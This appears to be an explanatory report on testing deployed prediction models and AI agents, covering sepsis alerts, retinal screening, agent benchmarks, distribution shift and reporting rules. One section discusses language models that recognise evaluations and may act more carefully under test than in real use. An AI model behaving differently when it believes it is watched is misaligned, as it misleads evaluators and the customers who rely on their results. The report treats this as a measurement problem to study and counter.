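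In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model that each hospital can tune on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). It did better than the first version at all four, but according to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025. The table gives results at the threshold that catches 60% of the sepsis cases included in the analysis.

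| Health system | AUC | Threshold | Alarms that were correct | Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

The last column shows the effect of a missing field. Epic had found in its own tests that scores varied widely in a patient's first hour if no complete blood count was available, and it advised hospitals to disregard those scores. Patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count therefore had no usable score. If they count as missed, the 60% threshold catches 0.60 × 69.9% = 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

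Deleting the blood count from test records is easy and would reveal the unstable scores, but not how many sepsis cases the problem affects at a given hospital. That depends on how quickly the hospital draws blood and runs the test, and the share of cases affected is three times as large at Michigan as at Emory. Each hospital also has to find its own alarm threshold. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of even the patients with usable scores.

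Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest that the mix of cases explains some of the variation in AUC. The model did better at the two systems where most sepsis began in the emergency department than at the two where more of it began later in the stay. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives an even wider range of AUCs, from 0.47 to 0.83, for earlier outside tests of the model's first version.

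### Eye photographs in Thai clinics

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes a study of a Google model for detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The researchers observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand. Their visits took place over eight months, alongside a separate study of the model's accuracy (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

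The model rejected photographs below a set quality to avoid unreliable results. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the model rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Clinics told patients whose photographs were rejected to see a specialist on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Some nurses spent time retaking or editing rejected photographs. The software also had to upload each image, and one nurse said a slow connection had limited screening to ten patients in two hours.

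A tester could have darkened and blurred good photographs to measure how quickly the rejection rate rose, and a test on a slow network would have exposed the delays. Neither test would have predicted how many photographs would be dark in a particular clinic or how far a patient whose photograph was rejected would have to travel. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* reports that the share of images rejected in a prospective Thai study ranged from 8% to 39%, which is too wide a range for a planner to replace with an average.

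Evaluators would have had little warning of these problems from accuracy alone. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a prospective study of 7,651 Thai patients between December 2018 and March 2020, reports that the system had an accuracy of 94.7% for sight-threatening disease. Beede's team addressed the problems in the clinics without a better model, by changing the rules so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images with the patient's records before anyone decided on a referral.

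### Members of the public asking for medical advice

*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised study with 1,298 members of the public. Participants read medical scenarios, then named conditions that might explain them and chose what to do, such as calling an ambulance or staying at home. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used any source they liked.

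The models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right action in 56.3% when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. Participants who used the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* attributes the poor results to how participants prompted the models.

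The three models are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for what is missing. The study's design is still useful because it tests the person and the model together. A tester could delete one symptom at a time from each scenario to learn which omissions change the model's advice, but not which symptoms people leave out or whether they follow good advice. Bean and colleagues also tried simulated patients, but these did not predict the failures they saw with people.

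### Tests rebuilt from real sessions

Developers with access to production traffic can turn it into repeatable tests. Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DuMateBench*, did this with 200 tasks from user sessions on DuMate, a commercial platform for office and coding agents. They built each task as follows:

1. Choose one request from a session, with help from Claude Opus 4.8, and cut the record just before it.
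2. Restore the files as they were at that moment, and remove everything the original agent produced afterwards.
3. Merge the user's messages about the request into one self-contained instruction.
4. Have people check that the task is faithful to the original, solvable and free of private data.

The restored workspaces keep old drafts and irrelevant files, which few people would think of inventing. The researchers then added two more kinds of fault, missing libraries and occasional network failures. The network failures are fairly mild. Every 45 seconds during a run, there is a 0.35 probability that address lookups will fail for six seconds, so on average they fail less than 5% of the time.

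For one experiment, Niu and colleagues also added duplicate, outdated and conflicting files. They ran five agent programs, all using the model Opus 4.8. The scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, combine fixed checks with a language model's rating of the result.

| Agent program | Original clutter | Heavy added clutter | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuMate | 85.5 | 83.8 | 1.7 |
| Hermes | 81.8 | 61.7 | 20.1 |
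| Claude Code | 81.4 | 62.9 | 18.5 |
| OpenCode | 79.8 | 69.4 | 10.5 |
| OpenClaw | 58.2 | 48.7 | 9.5 |

The model is the same in every row, so the differences come from the software around it. A developer who tests only the language model would miss them. Hermes ranked second on the original files but fourth after the additions, so a ranking on moderately untidy workspaces may not hold on very untidy ones.

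DuMate's small loss deserves some caution. Several of the researchers work at Baidu, whose platform supplied the sessions, and DuMate, the platform's own agent, came first. It may be better adapted to the habits of the platform's users than its competitors are. The added clutter is also artificial, so the loss column shows the results of a perturbation test on realistic base rows, not an estimate of the losses that real clutter causes.

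Cleaning the sessions removed some of the noise that made them realistic. In the cleaned version, a user who originally spread a request over five messages and changed a detail in the fourth gives one complete instruction. The reviewers had good reason, since an ambiguous task has no clear right answer, but the benchmark can't measure how agents handle users who make ambiguous requests.

### User behaviour taken from logs

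In *Beyond Ideal Instruction*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) listed six kinds of difficult user behaviour, such as leaving out information or switching goals, and used GPT-5.4 to look for them in 1,000 English conversations from WildChat. The model detected such behaviour in 22.6% of the conversations, and omitted information was the most common kind.

The RUT-Bench benchmark has 234 tasks in which an agent must use tools to change the state of a simulated service. Each task comes in seven versions, one with a clear, cooperative user and one for each of six kinds of difficult user behaviour. The table gives the success rates, in percent, for GPT-5.4, which did best overall of the 19 models, and the average for the five commercial models in the top group.

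| User behaviour | GPT-5.4 | Five commercial models |
|---|---|---|
| Clear and cooperative | 44.0 | 42.9 |
| Switches goals | 41.5 | 39.3 |
| Adds irrelevant information | 38.5 | 35.9 |
| Is impatient or hostile | 37.2 | 38.1 |
| Sets contradictory conditions | 40.2 | 33.7 |
| Mentions options that don't exist | 35.5 | 31.8 |
| Leaves out information | 24.8 | 23.5 |

Omitted information did by far the most damage, which agrees with the medical study. AgentNoiseBench found only a limited effect from vague requests, so leaving out details is probably not equivalent to being vague. In RUT-Bench, a program removes essential details such as times or places, but a checker requires that the agent can still infer them from the context. The user's messages are fixed in advance, so an agent that sensibly asks for the missing time may never get an answer.

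GPT-5.4's overall score of 37.3% weights every version equally, as if six users in seven were difficult. In WildChat, fewer than one conversation in four involved a difficult user. If 22.6% of users were difficult and the six kinds were equally common, the same results would give a success rate of 0.774 × 44.0 + 0.226 × 36.3 = 42.3%. Even if all the difficult users left out information, the rate would be 39.7%. In both cases, most of GPT-5.4's failures would occur with cooperative users.

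Strict scoring may explain some of those failures, because the agent has to make every required tool call in an allowed order as well as reach the right final state. An agent that issues the correct refund but skips a required lookup fails. RUT-Bench takes its kinds of behaviour from production, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a language model wrote the difficult messages, which may lack the hesitations and oddities of real ones.

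### Models that recognise a test

Another problem with synthetic text is that a language model may recognise it as a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell test cases from real interactions in a mixed set of 1,000. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Both recognised tests of agents more easily than tests in ordinary chat.

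Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change the answer. A model that detects signs of a test can't read a smudged payslip any better, but it might follow a refund policy more strictly or ask for confirmation more often. A good result would then overstate how carefully it acts with real customers. A conventional loan model can't recognise a test, but it can still react to traces left by the editing program.

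Production traffic partly solves this problem. OpenAI's *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (2025) describes taking real ChatGPT conversations without identifying details, cutting them before a reply and having a new model write that reply. Everything the model reads comes from real use. Agents are harder to test this way because someone has to simulate the tools after the cut, and an implausible database entry can reveal that the tools are simulated.

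### Outcomes that are missing, late or altered

Production results are themselves an imperfect measure of a model's accuracy. Suppose a model approves 700 of 1,000 applicants and 35 of them default. The lender knows that 665 approvals were right, but not how many of the 300 refused applicants would have repaid. The model's accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 66.5%, if all of them would have repaid, to 96.5%, if none would.

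The lender can narrow this range by approving a few refused applicants at random. If it approves 30 of the 300 and 12 default, it can estimate that 40% of the refusals were right and that overall accuracy is about 78.5%. The 95% margin of error is still roughly 5 points, and the lender loses money on the 12 bad loans.

Outcomes also arrive late. A lender that judges two-year loans after six months has seen only the early defaults, and the borrowers who default early may differ from those who default later. By the time the lender has complete results, the applicant pool may have changed again.

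The system's own actions can also change the outcome. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, among other criteria. An alarm may prompt those orders, which would make the alarm more likely to count as correct. The researchers warn that this could have inflated the accuracy they measured. They found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new model was introduced, and the hospitals had already used alarms from the old one. This is reassuring, but the rate could have stayed stable even if different patients received the label.

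The opposite bias is also possible. If an alarm leads to early treatment that prevents sepsis, the alarm looks false. A perturbation test avoids this problem because no doctor acts on an edited record, but it still depends on the original label.

### Detecting a shift before the outcomes arrive

A lender can monitor incoming applications without waiting for repayments. One common measure in credit scoring is the population stability index (PSI). The lender divides a column into groups and compares each group's old share, eᵢ, with its new share, aᵢ:

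PSI = Σᵢ (aᵢ − eᵢ) · ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Suppose unreadable debt ratios rise from 2% to 10% of applications. Then

PSI = 0.08 · ln(0.10/0.02) + (−0.08) · ln(0.90/0.98) = 0.136

As a rule of thumb, values below 0.1 are minor and values above 0.25 are large, so this one is moderate. The index doesn't measure how the model handles unreadable ratios, but a perturbation test can. If blanking out the ratio lowers accuracy from 95% to 50%, and the real unreadable cases are similar, then an extra 8% of applications with unreadable ratios should lower overall accuracy by about 0.08 × 45 = 3.6 points.

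Checking one column at a time misses changes in how columns relate to each other. For example, the shares of online applicants and of short credit histories can both stay the same while online applicants, who used to have short histories, start to have long ones. To catch this, the lender can train a classifier to distinguish last year's rows from this month's. With hundreds of thousands of rows, though, almost any method will find some difference, and most of these differences are harmless.

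No check on the inputs alone can reveal pure concept shift, because the applications look the same as before.

### Dividing an observed drop

Once the lender has enough repayment outcomes, it can estimate how much of a drop in the model's performance came from a change in who applies and how much from a change in how applicants' data relates to repayment. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) gives a method for this. One of its examples is a model trained on West Virginia data and used in Maryland, where there are enough outcomes to evaluate a model but too few to train a new one.

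Let P be the old population and Q the new one. R_P(x) and R_Q(x) are the model's average loss on cases with inputs x in each. The obvious comparison would hold the old losses fixed and average them over the new applicants. This fails if some of the new applicants are of a kind that never appeared before, because they have no old loss. The method therefore compares the two populations on a shared distribution of inputs, S, which gives weight only to kinds of case found in both. One choice is

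s(x) ∝ p(x) · q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

where p, q and s are the shares of cases with inputs x. The increase in loss then splits into three parts:

E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + (E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P]) + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

Only the relation between the inputs and the outcome changes in the middle part, and only the mix of inputs changes in the outer parts. An invented example has three kinds of applicant.

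| Applicant | Old share | New share | Shared distribution | Old error | New error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 80% | 40% | 67% | 4% | 6% |
| Self-employed | 20% | 40% | 33% | 10% | 15% |
| Paid through an app | 0% | 20% | 0% | unknown | 30% |
| **Average error** | | | | 5.2% | 14.4% |

On the shared distribution, the average error is 6% with the old error rates and 9% with the new ones. Of the total increase of 9.2 points, 0.8 come from the move from the old mix to the shared one, 3 from the changed relation, and 5.4 from the move from the shared mix to the new one. The lender would therefore gain most from studying applicants who are now more common or entirely new, especially those paid through an app. If the changed relation had contributed most, the lender would need recent repayment records for familiar kinds of applicant, or a new column that explains why they now behave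 differently.

Real tables rarely contain two identical rows, so the lender has to estimate the losses and the shared distribution with further models, which can be wrong. The division also depends on which columns the lender records. A rise in interest rates that appears in no column counts as a changed relation. If a supplier switches from monthly to yearly incomes, the method may attribute the damage to new kinds of applicant, even though the applicants are the same.

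Averages can also hide large losses in small subgroups. For example, a 1-point rise in a lender's overall error rate may come entirely from a 10-point rise among a tenth of applicants. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) starts from the simpler division between changes in the inputs and changes in their relation to the outcome, then searches for subgroups that either kind of change has substantially harmed. An expert first sets the minimum subgroup size and loss that matter, and the method then looks for the variables responsible.

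## How to report what a perturbation test covers

If a tester tells a lender that 5% of a loan model's decisions flipped, the lender can't judge whether that is bad without knowing which applications the tester edited, what changed in them, whether the decisions should have flipped, and how often the same change occurs among its own customers. Published evaluations often leave out this kind of information.

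### What published evaluations leave out

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 conference articles from 2018 to 2024, each of which introduced a benchmark for language models. (Bean also led the study of people who asked language models for medical advice.)

| What the article contains | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
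| Some evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| A comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results | 16.0% |
| Complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

The 53.4% figure is generous because it includes articles whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. In the 84% of articles without uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, readers must judge for themselves whether a two-point lead is due to chance. The percentages are approximate, since a second reviewer read 46 of the articles and agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that AI companies publish outside conferences.

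Dhar and colleagues sorted their 257 papers into 22 concerns about evaluation and compared these with the checklists that authors complete when they submit to two leading venues, ACL and NeurIPS. The ACL checklist covers 8 of the concerns and the NeurIPS checklist covers 6. Both have items on statistical tests and the scope of the authors' claims, but neither has an item on the choice between typical and adversarial test cases, or on whether a test measures what it is supposed to. An author can therefore complete either checklist without explaining why they edited some fields in a perturbation test and not others. The 257 papers discuss how to evaluate, so the review doesn't show how many evaluators report uncertainty in practice.

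### What laws and guidelines require

The practice of publishing a model's tested conditions alongside its scores goes back to *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019), which proposed a short document to accompany each released model. A model card lists intended uses, out-of-scope uses, evaluation data and known caveats. It also breaks down results by relevant factors, such as groups of people, camera types or lighting conditions. The template has no field for an edit, its strength or a flip rate, though a developer could add these to the results.

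TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist from 2024, covers studies that develop or evaluate clinical prediction models. Authors should describe the patients, report performance with confidence intervals, and point out differences between the development and evaluation data. They should also explain how users of the model ought to handle missing or poor-quality inputs. This item comes closest to perturbation testing, but authors can satisfy it by describing a procedure. For example, a hospital could write that staff should disregard sepsis scores when the blood count is missing, even if it never measured how a missing count affects the scores.

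US bank supervisors used to be much more specific. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told banks to make small changes to a model's inputs, where appropriate, and check that the outputs stayed within an expected range. It recommended changing several inputs at once to find unexpected interactions, and trying extreme values to find where a model stops working. A bank that followed this advice might well have caught a model that fails only when the income field is blank and the payslip is smudged.

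In April 2026, the agencies replaced that text with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The new guidance mentions tests on data from outside the development sample and from later periods, and it makes finding a model's limitations part of validation. Its passages on testing and validation don't mention sensitivity analysis or extreme inputs. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the agencies also withdrew the OCC's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models.

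The guidance isn't enforceable. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. It excludes generative and agentic AI, so it covers a bank's loan model but not its AI customer-service agent. KPMG (2026) reports that the agencies plan to request information on AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

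The EU's AI Act is binding, but its main duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. Under Article 13, providers will have to state in the instructions for use the levels of accuracy and robustness they tested the system for, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect those levels. Annex IV will require technical documentation that covers the test procedures, the main characteristics of the test data and the limits of the system's performance, and includes signed and dated test reports. Article 15 will require systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. It also lists adversarial examples among the security threats that providers should address.

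These provisions don't specify which errors a provider should simulate, how strong to make them or how to score the results. One provider could report a single average over 30 edits, while another could report a flip rate for each edit. An amending law postponed the duties, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products.

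In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST published draft voluntary guidance for evaluating language models, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (AI 800-2). An international network of government bodies still referred evaluators to the draft in July. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft discusses sensitivity analysis and repeated trials, and it recommends that evaluators qualify their claims and consider publishing results for each test item. It also warns that changes in prompt format or in an agent's environment can affect results in ways that the statistical analysis doesn't capture.

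The Princeton team, which also wrote *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, wants NIST to go further than its draft and have reports include the effects of perturbations and the variation between runs. It also wants evaluators to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement, whereas the draft presents them mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The team is recommending its own framework, but the request is reasonable because an agent's decisions can vary a lot between identical runs.

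The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) has ten members, including the EU, the UK and the US. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) advises outside evaluators to define what they are measuring, specify the scope and acknowledge what they exclude, in wording almost identical to the checklist by Bean, Kearns and colleagues. It also recommends test conditions that resemble actual use. It does not cover evaluations of agents or the interpretation of results, so an evaluator who follows it would disclose an edit but get no help in explaining what the edited score means for a user.

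### Items for a perturbation report

None of these documents lists everything a reader needs to know about an edited test. The following items would let a lender or hospital judge whether a result applies to its own cases.

| The report states | Reason |
|---|---|
| The intended use, and the people or cases it covers | A model that works for first-time borrowers may fail for business owners. |
| The exact system, including its cut-off, instructions and tools | The same language model can score differently inside different agent programs. |
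| Where the base rows came from, and how many of them suit each edit | A flip rate covers only the rows that the tester could edit, and rows near the cut-off flip more often. |
| Each edit, its strength, any linked fields that changed and the expected decision | "Typos added" could mean one or ten, and some edits should change the decision. |
| Who checked the correct answers, and how many edited rows they rejected | Wrong labels look like model errors, and strict checks can remove the hardest valid rows. |
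| Edits that the tester considered but left out | Readers may otherwise take an untested condition for a harmless one. |
| The number of runs per row | A language model may change its decision without any edit. |
| For each edit, how many pairs got better or worse, with an interval | An average can hide flips that cancel out. |
| The score on the same rows before editing | An edited score of 90% could follow a fall from 99% or no fall at all. |
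| Whether developers saw the edits or trained on them | Good results on familiar edits say little about unfamiliar ones. |
| How often each edit's real counterpart occurs in use, and how the tester knows | Readers can't estimate the effect on production accuracy without a frequency. |

The population matters even when accuracy stays the same. On the lender's records, in which half the borrowers defaulted, model A was right about 95% of defaulters and 95% of repayers. Suppose only 5% of ordinary applicants would default and A's error rates don't change. Out of 10,000 applicants, A would correctly decline 475 future defaulters and wrongly decline 475 people who would have repaid. Its accuracy would still be 95%, but half of its refusals would be mistakes. The lender couldn't see this from a report that gave only the accuracy and left out the share of defaulters in the test.

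Errors in the answer key can also affect some measures much more than others. In its comment to NIST, the Princeton University team reports that removing τ-bench tasks with known grading errors improved almost every agent's score for how well its confidence predicted its success. An agent that solves a task and is confident about it looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. A report should therefore state how many labels the tester corrected, and whether anyone checked the labels on rows where the model passed.

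### Edits that the tester left out

A tester who runs many edits and reports only the best results can make a model look more consistent than it is. Suppose that 3% of a model's decisions flip under each of 20 edits, and the tester tries each edit on 100 rows. The chance of seeing no flips under a given edit is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 4.8%. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 edits produces no flips is 1 − (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰)²⁰, or about 62%. A report on that edit alone would show a flip rate of 0% instead of 3%.

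To prevent this, the tester can list every planned edit before running any of them, then account for each one in the report. The tester may have a good reason to omit an edit, such as not knowing the correct decision for the edited row or lacking real examples to imitate. Bean, Kearns and colleagues similarly recommend that benchmark authors attach the completed checklist and explain each item they skipped. NAAIMES advises evaluators who adjust a test as they go to document each change, their reason for it and its effect on the results. Such a record would have been useful for AgentNoiseBench, where Wang and colleagues repeatedly revised the wording of the noise to make it more harmful.

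A long list of omissions can still mislead if it gives every untested condition the same prominence. A lender that receives hundreds of smudged payslips a week but has not tested its system on them should say so near the top of its report, and can list an untested rare date format in an appendix.

### Cases and repeated runs

Readers need both the number of cases and the number of runs, because the two reduce different kinds of uncertainty. Let pᵢ be the probability that a language model decides file i correctly. If the tester draws n files at random and runs each one m times, the standard error of the average accuracy is

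SE = √( Var(p)/n + E[p(1 − p)]/(nm) )

The first term comes from the choice of files and the second from the model's varying answers. Suppose p averages 0.8, its variance between files is 0.09, and p(1 − p) averages 0.07.

| Files | Runs per file | Total answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.0 points |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 3.2 points |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 1.8 points |

With 100 files, no number of repeated runs can bring the standard error below 3 points. If the tester only wants the average, new files are a better use of 500 answers. The tester needs repeated runs to find out whether the model fails on the same files every time or on different ones. If it fails on the same files, the lender could send those to a loan officer.

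If a report gives only "500 answers", the reader can't tell which design the tester used. In AI 800-3, NIST uses a statistical model to divide the variation in results into its sources and to estimate how hard each test item is, and demonstrates the method on 22 language models and three benchmarks. A tester with a small budget can serve much the same purpose by publishing the result of every run on every row.

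Full records of an agent's actions can reveal even more. The Princeton University team had a language model check τ-bench transcripts against a list of rules, and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations for all the models it tested, which a final success rate wouldn't have shown. But transcripts from real customers contain private data, so a company may be able to share them only with an auditor.

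### A scope statement for the two loan models

The lender in the running example could attach the following statement to its comparison of models A and B. The results come from the original example, but the dates, the checks and some details of the lender's plans are new.

> This test compares two models that recommend approving or declining personal loans. The lender drew 1,000 past loans at random from its 2024 records and kept them out of training. Half the borrowers repaid and half defaulted, so defaults are far more common than among ordinary applicants. The records exclude applicants whom the lender declined, and every row has a readable debt ratio. Each model was right on 950 of the unedited rows, or 95% (95% interval: about 93.6% to 96.4%). The lender then swapped "branch" and "online" in every row and left the other fields unchanged. The application channel has no effect on repayment,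 so the recorded outcomes remained correct. Two loan officers checked 100 edited rows and found no contradictions. The models' developers had not seen this edit. Model A changed none of its decisions (95% upper limit: 0.3%). Model B changed all of them and was right on only 50 rows, a fall of 90 points (95% interval: 87.3 to 92.7). Both models gave identical decisions when the lender ran the rows a second time. The lender plans to open its online form to all customers and expects this to weaken the link between channel and repayment, but doesn't know by how much. It postponed a test with the debt ratio blanked out because it had not yet collected real unreadable payslips to imitate. It has also not tested wrong units, several faults in one application, or applicants from other years. Model B breaks the lender's policy against decisions based on the application channel. This test doesn't show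 how accurate either model will be after launch.

When the lender opened the form, model A's accuracy fell 4.5 points to 90.5%, entirely because of unreadable debt ratios, which the statement lists as untested. A manager who read the statement would have known to ask how many payslips arrive unreadable and could have sent those applications to a loan officer, though nobody could have calculated the size of the loss from it.

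The statement is also specific enough for later evidence to disprove it. If an analyst later found that branch staff check applicants' debts more carefully, the channel might affect repayment. The recorded outcomes would no longer be reliable answers for the edited rows, and readers would know which result to discard.

### "Robust", "ready for production" and "generalises"

The data on model A support this statement: "Swapping the application channel changed none of model A's decisions on 1,000 past loans. The lender has tested no other edit." Calling model A "robust" on a product page would suggest that it also withstands changes nobody has tried. Calling model B "not robust" would be just as vague, since blanking out the debt ratio doesn't affect B.

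"Ready for production" combines a measurement with a decision about acceptable risk. That decision depends on how much harm each mistake would do and on whether a person checks the output. The Princeton University team points out that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist someone but not to act alone. The lender could instead write: "Model A was right on 95% of past loans with readable debt ratios. Loan officers will decide all other applications until the lender has tested the model on them." The second sentence limits how the model is used, and the Federal Reserve guidance recommends such limits, or closer monitoring, when a bank has to use a model before validation is complete.

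A report that a model generalises should specify the cases or changes it covers. Model A's held-out score is evidence about other borrowers from the same records, and the swap adds evidence about one kind of change. Together they support this claim: "If the debt ratio stays readable and keeps the same relation to repayment, a change in the mix of branch and online applicants should leave model A's accuracy near 95%." The lender can check this prediction once enough new borrowers have repaid or defaulted. It doesn't extend to a recession, which could change how often people with a given debt ratio default.

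If an agent succeeds once on each of 26 rephrased airline requests, its developer can report 26 successes on 26 requests, but the result doesn't show that the agent "handles any phrasing". The developer can also name the model that wrote the rewordings and add that the true failure rate could still be as high as about 11%.

### One summary score

A report with dozens of results is hard to use when choosing between systems. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* uses 12 metrics, 15 models and two benchmarks, which could produce 360 numbers. NIST wants better evaluation reports partly to inform purchases, and its AI centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration to support AI evaluation during federal procurement.

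A buyer who compares several results has to weigh them against each other anyway. A summary score with published weights at least makes the weighting visible, so a losing vendor or an auditor can challenge it. It can also show a trend, as when the Princeton team used its overall score to argue that agents' reliability has improved much more slowly than their accuracy.

The main objection is that a good average can hide a serious failure. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, the overall score is

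R = (consistency + predictability + robustness) / 3

and robustness is itself the average of three scores, for failing tools, changed formats and rephrased requests. Each of the three therefore has a weight of one ninth. If an agent loses 30% of its accuracy when customers rephrase their requests, its overall score falls by only 0.033, which better consistency could easily offset. The paper presents equal weights as a default and recommends that users look at the individual metrics that matter to them.

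It also keeps safety out of the overall score, because an average would make rare disasters look small. Its separate safety score is

Safety = 1 − P(violation) · E[severity given a violation]

where severity runs from 0.25 for minor violations to 1 for the worst. This score can hide the same kind of difference. One agent breaks a rule in 4% of tasks, always with minor consequences. Another does so in 1% of tasks, always with the most severe consequences. Both score 0.99, but a company might accept an agent that sometimes forgets to log a call and reject one that occasionally deletes customer accounts. The score is useful only if readers can also see the frequency and severity separately.

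Weights can be arbitrary even when nobody appears to have chosen them. Swapping the application channel leaves model A at 95% and model B at 5%. Blanking out the debt ratio leaves A at 50% and B at 95%. If a tester averages over these two edits, A scores 72.5% and B scores 50%. If a colleague then adds two more ways to make the ratio unreadable, with the same results, A's average falls to 61.25% and B's rises to 72.5%.

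| Edits in the test set | Weight of the swap | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One swap, one unreadable ratio | 1/2 | 72.5% | 50.0% |
| One swap, three unreadable ratios | 1/4 | 61.3% | 72.5% |

The colleague has reversed the ranking without learning anything new about either model. If w is the weight of the swap, A's lead over B in percentage points is

90w − 45(1 − w) = 135w − 45

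so A is ahead whenever the swap has more than a third of the weight. Testers who don't know how common each condition is in production can report this break-even point instead of a single average. The lender then has to decide only whether misleading channels matter at least half as much as unreadable ratios, a question that its own staff may be able to answer.

When the frequencies are known, the objection about arbitrary weights mostly doesn't apply. The production accuracies of 90.5% for A and 70% for B are also weighted averages, but their weights are shares of the lender's applications. The lender may still want to weight mistakes by how serious they are. NAAIMES gives the example of hiring systems, where one company might want to avoid missing strong candidates and another might want to filter out weak ones. The two companies could reasonably rank the same systems in opposite orders.

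Results on rules that a system must never break shouldn't be averaged with other results. Under the lender's policy, B's dependence on the channel disqualifies it regardless of its accuracy, just as the Princeton team treats safety violations as a hard limit. A buyer can exclude every system that breaks such a rule and then rank the others by a score weighted for the buyer's own cases. Buyers can do this only if the tester publishes the separate results, and preferably the result for each row, alongside the summary score.
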